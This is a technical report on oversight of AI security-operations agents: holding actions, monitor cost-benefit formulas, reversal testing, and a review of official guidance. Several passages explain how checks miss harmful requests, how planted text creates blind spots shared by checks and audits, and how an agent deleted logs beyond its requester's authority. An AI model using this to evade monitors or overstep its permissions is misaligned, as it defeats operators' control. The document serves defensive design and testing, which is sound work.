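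### Holding files before they leave

A file can't be recalled once someone outside has read it, so the gateway has to hold outgoing files before sending them. When the agent asks to send a file, the gateway can quarantine it and tell the agent that the request is pending. A check then scans the contents for passwords and personal data and compares the recipient with the list in the ticket. If the check finds a problem, an analyst decides whether to send the file.

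This check blocks the file's release, but the agent can continue with other work while it waits. A ten-minute wait rarely matters when the agent is sharing a report. It matters more when a contractor needs a malware sample to stop an attack, so before an incident the company should list such contractors and the types of file they may receive.

Sending a link instead of the file leaves a little more time to catch a mistake. The company can cancel the link until the recipient opens it, which might help if somebody quickly notices that the address is wrong. The link should work only for the named recipient and expire after a day or so.

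Like any check at a gateway, quarantine works only if the network blocks the agent's other routes to the outside.

### Reversal scripts and trial runs

SENTINEL-RL, the security operations center design by Vallabhaneni and colleagues, lets the agent take only reversible actions on its own. It puts a reversal script for each action in the incident ticket, where an analyst can run it with one click. Before any containment action, the system tries the command on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network, to predict whether other services would fail, and attaches the predicted effects to the incident record.

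The paper contradicts itself on what the agent may do without human approval. In one passage, reversible containment runs automatically once a second model has checked the reasoning, but in others a person must approve any change to infrastructure or configuration. A company that copied the design would first have to resolve the contradiction.

The paper's tests don't cover the scripts or the simulation. The system took a median of 6.33 seconds from the first warning to a recommendation, but that excludes the time to run a trial on the digital twin and write a script, both of which would further delay containment.

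Roy and Singh propose that AgentSOC start with a dry run, which changes nothing but records what a response would have done and offers a way to roll it back. The system carries out the response only if network conditions meet its requirements. It is then supposed to monitor the result and flag a rollback if the containment didn't work.

The prototype went through only dry runs on the synthetic network of 50 nodes. Roy and Singh list connections to production systems, with rollback, as future work. In both designs, undoing an action is therefore still a proposal, whereas customers can already use the cloud providers' holds.

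A dry run can catch a wrong account name or a missing permission with little effort. A simulation can catch more, such as a server that other machines depend on, but only if its map of the network is up to date. Neither would have shown that the folder on the file server belonged to the accounts department, unless someone had recorded its owner.

In Podala Narasimha's scheme, an agent proposes changes to a cloud system as pull requests, and standard deployment software applies them after a person approves them. The version history keeps the earlier settings, so rolling back returns the system to a known state without relying on a script that the agent wrote. But the history doesn't contain customers' data, so it can't restore a deleted database.

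A company can test a reversal by letting the agent make a change on a test machine, reversing it, and checking whether users and programs can work again. Comparing the settings alone isn't enough. The company should also time the reversal, because that time counts towards the minimum hold. If 30 reversals out of 30 succeed, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%, at the 95% confidence level. If an action's reversal fails in these tests, the company should treat the action as irreversible until someone fixes the reversal.

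## Choosing and testing the monitor for each action

After a company has made its agent's actions as reversible as it can, it still has to decide whether to add a blocking check before each one. The company audits every action afterward regardless, because investigators need the record. A rough calculation is enough to decide many cases.

### What a blocking check adds to an audit

The calculation needs seven quantities for each kind of action:

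- *p*, the chance that the action is harmful
- *H*, the full harm in dollars if nobody intervenes
- *r*, the share of that harm that the audit can still prevent or repair
- *m*, the check's miss rate
- *b*, the check's false-block rate
- *F*, the cost of one false block
- *L*, the cost of delaying one action for the check

With the audit alone, the expected loss is *p*(1 − *r*)*H*. With a check in front of it, only the harmful actions that the check misses go ahead, so the expected loss falls to *pm*(1 − *r*)*H*. The difference is the benefit of the check:

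*p*(1 − *m*)(1 − *r*)*H*

The check also has costs. An action is legitimate with probability 1 − *p*, and the check then refuses it with probability *b*, at a cost of *F*. Every action also waits, at a cost of *L*. The company should add the check when:

*p*(1 − *m*)(1 − *r*)*H* > (1 − *p*)*bF* + *L*

The cost of the audit is the same with or without the check, so it drops out.

### Two worked cases

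Both cases use the error rates that Anthropic measured for auto mode, *m* = 0.17 and *b* = 0.004. Those rates come from coding tasks, and a security agent's check would probably make more errors. The other figures are invented.

Suppose the agent tries to delete a server's logs to free disk space. One in 1,000 such deletions is harmful and costs the company $500,000. An audit can repair only 5% of that damage. A false block costs $50, and the delay costs $1.

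- benefit: 0.001 × 0.83 × 0.95 × $500,000 ≈ $394
- cost: 0.999 × 0.004 × $50 + $1 ≈ $1.20

The check is clearly worth having. Now suppose the agent is about to isolate a machine. One isolation in 100 is a mistake that would cost $20,000 if nobody noticed, but an audit can prevent 95% of that loss because an analyst can reconnect the machine. A false block costs $500, since it leaves an intruder connected. Delay costs $50 a minute, so a half-second check costs $0.42.

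- benefit: 0.01 × 0.83 × 0.05 × $20,000 = $8.30
- cost: 0.99 × 0.004 × $500 + $0.42 = $2.40

The half-second check is worthwhile, but a ten-minute wait for an analyst would cost $500 and bring a benefit of only $10, even if the analyst never made a mistake. The longest delay worth accepting here is about 7.6 seconds, which is enough time for a fast model and a slow one but not for an analyst.

The next table changes the assumptions to show where the answer flips.

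| Case | Benefit | Cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete logs, as above | $394 | $1.20 | Add the check |
| One deletion in a million is harmful | $0.39 | $1.20 | Audit alone |
| A locked copy exists, so *r* = 0.999 | $0.42 | $1.20 | Audit alone |
| A full disk is halting sales, so *L* = $500 | $394 | $500 | Audit alone |
| Isolate a machine, half-second check | $8.30 | $2.40 | Add the check |
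| One isolation in 1,000 is a mistake | $0.83 | $2.42 | Audit alone |
| The audit prevents 99% of the harm | $1.66 | $2.40 | Audit alone |
| Ten-minute wait for a person | $8.30 | $502 | Audit alone |
| Ten-minute wait, vital server (*H* = $1 million, *r* = 0.5) | $4,150 | $502 | Wait for the person |

Checking log deletions before they run is worthwhile unless *p* falls below about 1 in 330,000. Keeping a locked copy of the logs would make the check unnecessary, and may cost less. Isolation is a closer call, because the check is no longer worthwhile once fewer than about 1 isolation in 340 is a mistake.

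The last two rows assume that the person makes as few errors as auto mode. In Anthropic's study, the testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, the benefit for the vital server falls from $4,150 to $680, which is still more than the cost of waiting.

*L* is the hardest figure to estimate for containment. By the earlier estimate, an intruder has about a 0.03% chance of spreading during half a second. If a spread costs $100,000, the half-second costs about $29 when an intruder is on the machine, which is more than the check is worth. If one isolation in ten concerns a live intruder, the average cost is about $2.90, which is again less than the check is worth.

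### When the check and the audit miss the same things

The formula assumes that the audit repairs harm equally well whether the check would catch the action or miss it. This is optimistic if the same model runs both the check and the audit, or if both rely on the same misleading log entry. The audit then works best on the actions that the check would have stopped, so the check adds less.

If the audit repairs a share *r*ₘ of the harm from the actions that the check misses, the benefit becomes:

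*p*[(1 − *r*) − *m*(1 − *r*ₘ)]*H*

In the isolation case, the audit repairs 95% of the harm on average. If it repairs only 75% of the harm from the missed actions, the check's benefit drops from $8.30 to $1.50, which is less than its $2.40 cost. For log deletion, the benefit hardly changes because the audit can repair little of the harm.

Adding a second check has the same weakness. Two checks that each miss 17% of harmful actions would together miss about 3% if their misses were independent, but still 17% if they both missed the same actions.

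An attacker can deliberately create a shared blind spot by planting text that misleads every model that reads it. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* therefore advises against letting a language model determine a request's risk if it has read the same untrusted content as the agent. Fixed rules should determine the risk from the type of action, its target, and signals such as the time of day and recent anomalies. A model may also assess the risk, but its assessment should not override the rules.

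### When to forbid the action

A check can be worth adding and still leave too much risk. In the log-deletion case, the harm that remains after both the check and the audit is:

*pm*(1 − *r*)*H* = 0.001 × 0.17 × 0.95 × $500,000 ≈ $81

If the agent saves an analyst $20 worth of work by deleting the logs, the company loses about $61 on an average deletion even with the check. It would do better to copy the logs first, have an analyst decide, or forbid the deletion.

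The calculation is also no more reliable than the estimate of *p*. If the agent has deleted logs 300 times without harm, the true rate of harmful deletions could still be almost 1%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 deletions, all harmless, and changing the model would partly invalidate the count.

Expected cost is a poor guide to catastrophic harm. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $1,000, but the company might not survive losing $1 billion. If nobody can put an upper limit on the harm, a fixed prohibition is safer than a check that misses even a small share of harmful actions. Examples include deleting the only copy of an encryption key and a penetration-testing agent attacking a system outside its scope.

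A prohibition can be written in a few lines of code. Podala Narasimha publishes a Kubernetes policy that stops agents from deleting certain programs, reducing them to zero copies, or changing anything in the areas where the agents and the cluster's own controls run. If Kubernetes can't evaluate the policy, it refuses the request. The refusal message includes an instruction to propose the deletion as a pull request instead.

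The published example covers only two kinds of Kubernetes object, Deployments and StatefulSets, which manage running programs. Prohibiting deletion of the storage volumes that hold their data would need a separate rule. Anyone who writes a prohibition should therefore start with the data or service to protect and list every command that could destroy it.

### The file server, action by action

The next table lists the monitor for each action the agent might take during the suspected credential theft. "Check automatically" means that a fixed rule or a model checks the action. The audit covers every row, including refused requests.

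| Action | Monitor | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Search the central logs | Run and audit | The request stays inside the company |
| End the user's sessions or reset the password | Check automatically | The ticket lists the account |
| Isolate the unfamiliar machine | Check automatically | If the model is down, a fixed rule allows it |
| Exclude one file from scanning | Check automatically | The exclusion expires after two hours |
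| Remove the accounts department's folder | Hold | The agent moves it, and a separate program deletes it after 30 days |
| Delete the compromised account | Hold | The agent disables it now, and an administrator deletes it later |
| Send a malware sample to the company's contractor | Hold | The gateway first scans the file and matches the recipient |
| Isolate the file server | Require a person | The request goes to the front of the queue |
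| Wipe the unfamiliar machine | Require a person | Tested copies of its memory and disk exist |
| Clear the server's event log | Require a person | A locked copy exists |
| Disable one of the last administrator accounts | Require a person | Another working account can reverse it |
| Upload a company file to a public scanning service | Forbid | The agent may send the hash |
| Turn off logging or shorten its retention | Forbid | An administrator can do it if necessary |
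| Purge anything on hold, edit the ticket or extend its own permissions | Forbid | No exceptions |

If the agent could delete the folder but not move it, the request would have to go to a person, and the accounts department would depend on that person's judgement at 02:14.

Clearing the event log still needs a person even when a locked copy exists. The earlier calculation favoured an audit alone, but its *r* = 0.999 assumes the copy is complete. The last entries may not have reached the store, and these are the most likely to matter during a suspected theft. When no incident is suspected, the company could let the agent clear logs that it has already copied and compared with the originals.

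### An urgent action that nobody can undo

Sometimes no reversible substitute exists and waiting does as much harm as acting. Suppose the thief starts a program on the file server that overwrites the company's documents. Isolation doesn't stop the program because it is already on the server, and a new copy starts whenever the agent ends the old one. The agent can stop the damage only by cutting the power. That wipes the memory, which may contain the key to recover the overwritten files, and may corrupt other files the server is writing.

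The company can pre-authorise the agent to cut the power in such a case, or make it wait for an analyst. Suppose the program destroys $10,000 worth of work a minute, a mistaken shutdown costs $60,000, and there is a 10% chance that the agent has mistaken a legitimate encryption job for an attack. An analyst who never errs would prevent an average of $6,000 in losses from mistaken shutdowns (10% of $60,000), but waiting costs an average of $9,000 a minute (90% of $10,000). The wait is therefore worthwhile only if it lasts less than 40 seconds, and even a prioritised approval takes about four minutes.

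If the agent is wrong half the time, the analyst saves $30,000 and a four-minute wait costs $20,000, so waiting is better. With these figures, waiting becomes the better choice once the chance of a mistake rises above 40%.

Speed is the main argument for pre-authorisation. Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, reports a government warning that attackers' AI tools increase the speed and scale of intrusions but don't change the techniques. A company can therefore describe many urgent situations in advance. People also decide what to authorise better when they are calm and can consult the server's owner than during an attack.

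One reason to wait is that an attacker who learned the conditions that trigger a shutdown could imitate them and get the agent to shut down the server. The 10% estimate would then be far too low. The agent could also make the same mistake on every server at once, much as CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed millions of machines.

Official advice leans towards making agents wait before they take irreversible actions. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, tells defenders to limit autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". Cutting the power can be narrowly scoped and preapproved, but it can't be reversible. AWS accepts standing approvals for routine operations, each limited to a specific command or resource. It would exclude higher-risk operations or have someone reconfirm them at set intervals.

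Pre-authorisation is still reasonable for a few named machines, if the cost of waiting is high and the signs of attack are hard to fake. For the file server, the company could set these conditions:

- The storage system reports mass overwriting, and a hidden decoy file has changed.
- The agent has no way to alter either signal.
- No approved maintenance or encryption job is running.
- The approval covers one server and one shutdown, and expires after three months.
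- The agent pages the analyst at the same moment, and needs a person's approval before it shuts down a second server.

If any condition fails, the agent waits. The company should also try to remove the dilemma before an attack, for instance by taking frequent snapshots of the documents and storing them where neither the agent nor the server can delete them. A penetration-testing agent has no comparable reason to act without approval, because it can stop the test.

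### Testing the choice

The estimates of *m*, *b* and *L* need testing on the company's own systems. Five tests cover the main ways the arrangement can fail.

The company should first run the check for four weeks without enforcing it. The check records what it would have refused, while the existing approvals for irreversible actions stay in force. At 300 changes a day, this gives 8,400 verdicts. If the false-block rate is 0.4%, about 34 of them will be false blocks, enough to estimate that the rate is between roughly 0.26% and 0.54%. Someone has to judge each recorded refusal against its ticket. The trial can't show how the agent reacts to a refusal, so the company should next enforce the check on a few low-risk systems.

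A company should test the monitor by replaying known incidents, giving it only the information that was available at each moment. Cai and colleagues do this in their design for a test based on the Colonial Pipeline attack. The agents get incomplete logs, alerts that may be late or false, and user complaints that usually arrive after the technical signals. In the detection task, they have to give a verdict at each stage, for example every 30 minutes, and cite their evidence. That task doesn't score the agents' speed, so a company that borrows the design has to add its own measure of speed.

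A replay should include correct actions as well as harmful ones, because otherwise a check that refused every isolation would get a perfect score.

On a test copy of the network, the company sends harmful requests that the check ought to refuse. Some should use a permitted command on the wrong server, split one deletion into several harmless-looking steps, cite an expired ticket, or follow an instruction hidden in an alert. If the check catches all of 59 varied requests, its miss rate on requests of that kind is probably below 5%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 varied requests with no misses, since repeating one request would reveal very little about the others.

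The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, describes how the consultancy Knovel tested whether a property company's agents would reveal data to the wrong employees. Knovel used seven user accounts and four areas of the business, asked increasingly indirect questions from restricted accounts, and compared the answers with those that authorised accounts received. A security team could adapt this by testing each agent against each server to confirm that it can change only the servers on its ticket.

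The people who approve requests need testing too. IMDA suggests tracking how often they reject or change a request and how fast they answer. These figures can't distinguish careless approval from approval of good requests. To check for carelessness, testers can plant a harmful request among the real ones, provided the gateway can't execute it even if the analyst approves it.

One test measures how long it takes to stop the agent completely. Without warning, and preferably at night, someone tells the analyst on duty to stop the agent. The clock runs until every system refuses the agent's requests, including those that use tokens it obtained earlier. The test should cover copies of the agent and any other agents it has started.

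The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants organisations to decide before deployment who can stop the agent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The NCSC considers an agent unready if the organisation can't contain its actions. The most direct way to test containment is to stop the agent and time how long that takes.

**Testing what happens when the check fails.** The company disconnects the model, stops the backup system from responding, fills the approval queue and leaves a page unanswered. In each case, deletions should stop, but the pre-approved isolation of an ordinary laptop should still work. IMDA also recommends refusing by default when the agent attempts a new kind of action that no approval policy covers. The test should include one such action, because lists of rules tend to omit them.

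The company should repeat the relevant tests when it changes the agent's model or tools, or the check's instructions. It should compare the results with the figures it used in the formula. If the check misses 40% of harmful log deletions instead of 17%, it is still worth having, but the expected remaining harm rises from $81 to $190 per deletion.

### Where official guidance gives no thresholds

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, tells organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Under this guidance, system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval, such as system resets, connections out of the network and the deletion of critical records. Requests to delete logs should be quarantined until a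 person approves them.

One of its scenarios shows why. An agent that installs security patches is asked to patch every machine and "clean up the firewall logs". Its permissions allow both, so it deletes the logs, even though the person asking isn't on the IT team authorized to order this.

The same document advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would exclude most containment if taken literally. But in separate advice to defenders, published the same month, the directorate foresees agents carrying out several response plans at once, with human oversight of high-impact decisions. It also asks for human approval of "high impact or state-changing actions", which could cover all 300 of the agent's daily changes. This advice is workable only if humans can approve narrow, reversible actions in advance.

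AWS recommends a similarly demanding baseline, in which agents can read freely but one reviewer must approve even low-risk changes, with stricter approval for deletions, payments and messages to outsiders. Standing approvals can reduce the load. Without them, the reviewer would have to handle all 300 requests, even though AWS warns that people approve requests without thinking when everything is sent to them.

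AWS and IMDA give conflicting advice on what the reviewer should receive. AWS wants reviewers to have the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences. IMDA prefers a short request that makes the risk clear, and warns that an agent's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions. For an irreversible action, the reviewer should see the exact command and facts from other systems first, with the agent's reasoning available below.

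None of these documents gives a probability of harm, a dollar amount, a maximum miss rate or a longest acceptable wait. AWS tells customers to set time limits and adjust the thresholds between risk levels, but suggests no values. IMDA mentions payments above a predefined amount but doesn't specify the amount. Its most specific figure comes from an example of unusual behaviour, in which an agent picks a delivery route twice as long as the median.

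After the attack on Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) called for clear approval points, actions that people can review and reverse where necessary, and ways to interrupt an agent. It again left each organisation to set the thresholds. In October, NIST and two other US agencies followed with ten voluntary practices for incidents involving rogue agents, from preparation to recovery and reporting (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*).

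NIST may provide more detailed American rules through *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, a project to adapt its standard catalogue of security controls to AI. On October 20, 2026, the project's page still listed the overlays for single agents and groups of agents as proposed use cases.

A universal dollar threshold would make little sense, because an hour offline costs a hospital far more than it costs a small shop. Regulators could still require each company to write down its values for *p*, *r*, *H* and *L*, with the evidence for each. An auditor could then challenge an estimate. For example, if a company claimed that a backup makes 99.9% of the harm repairable, the auditor could ask when the company last restored a file from it.
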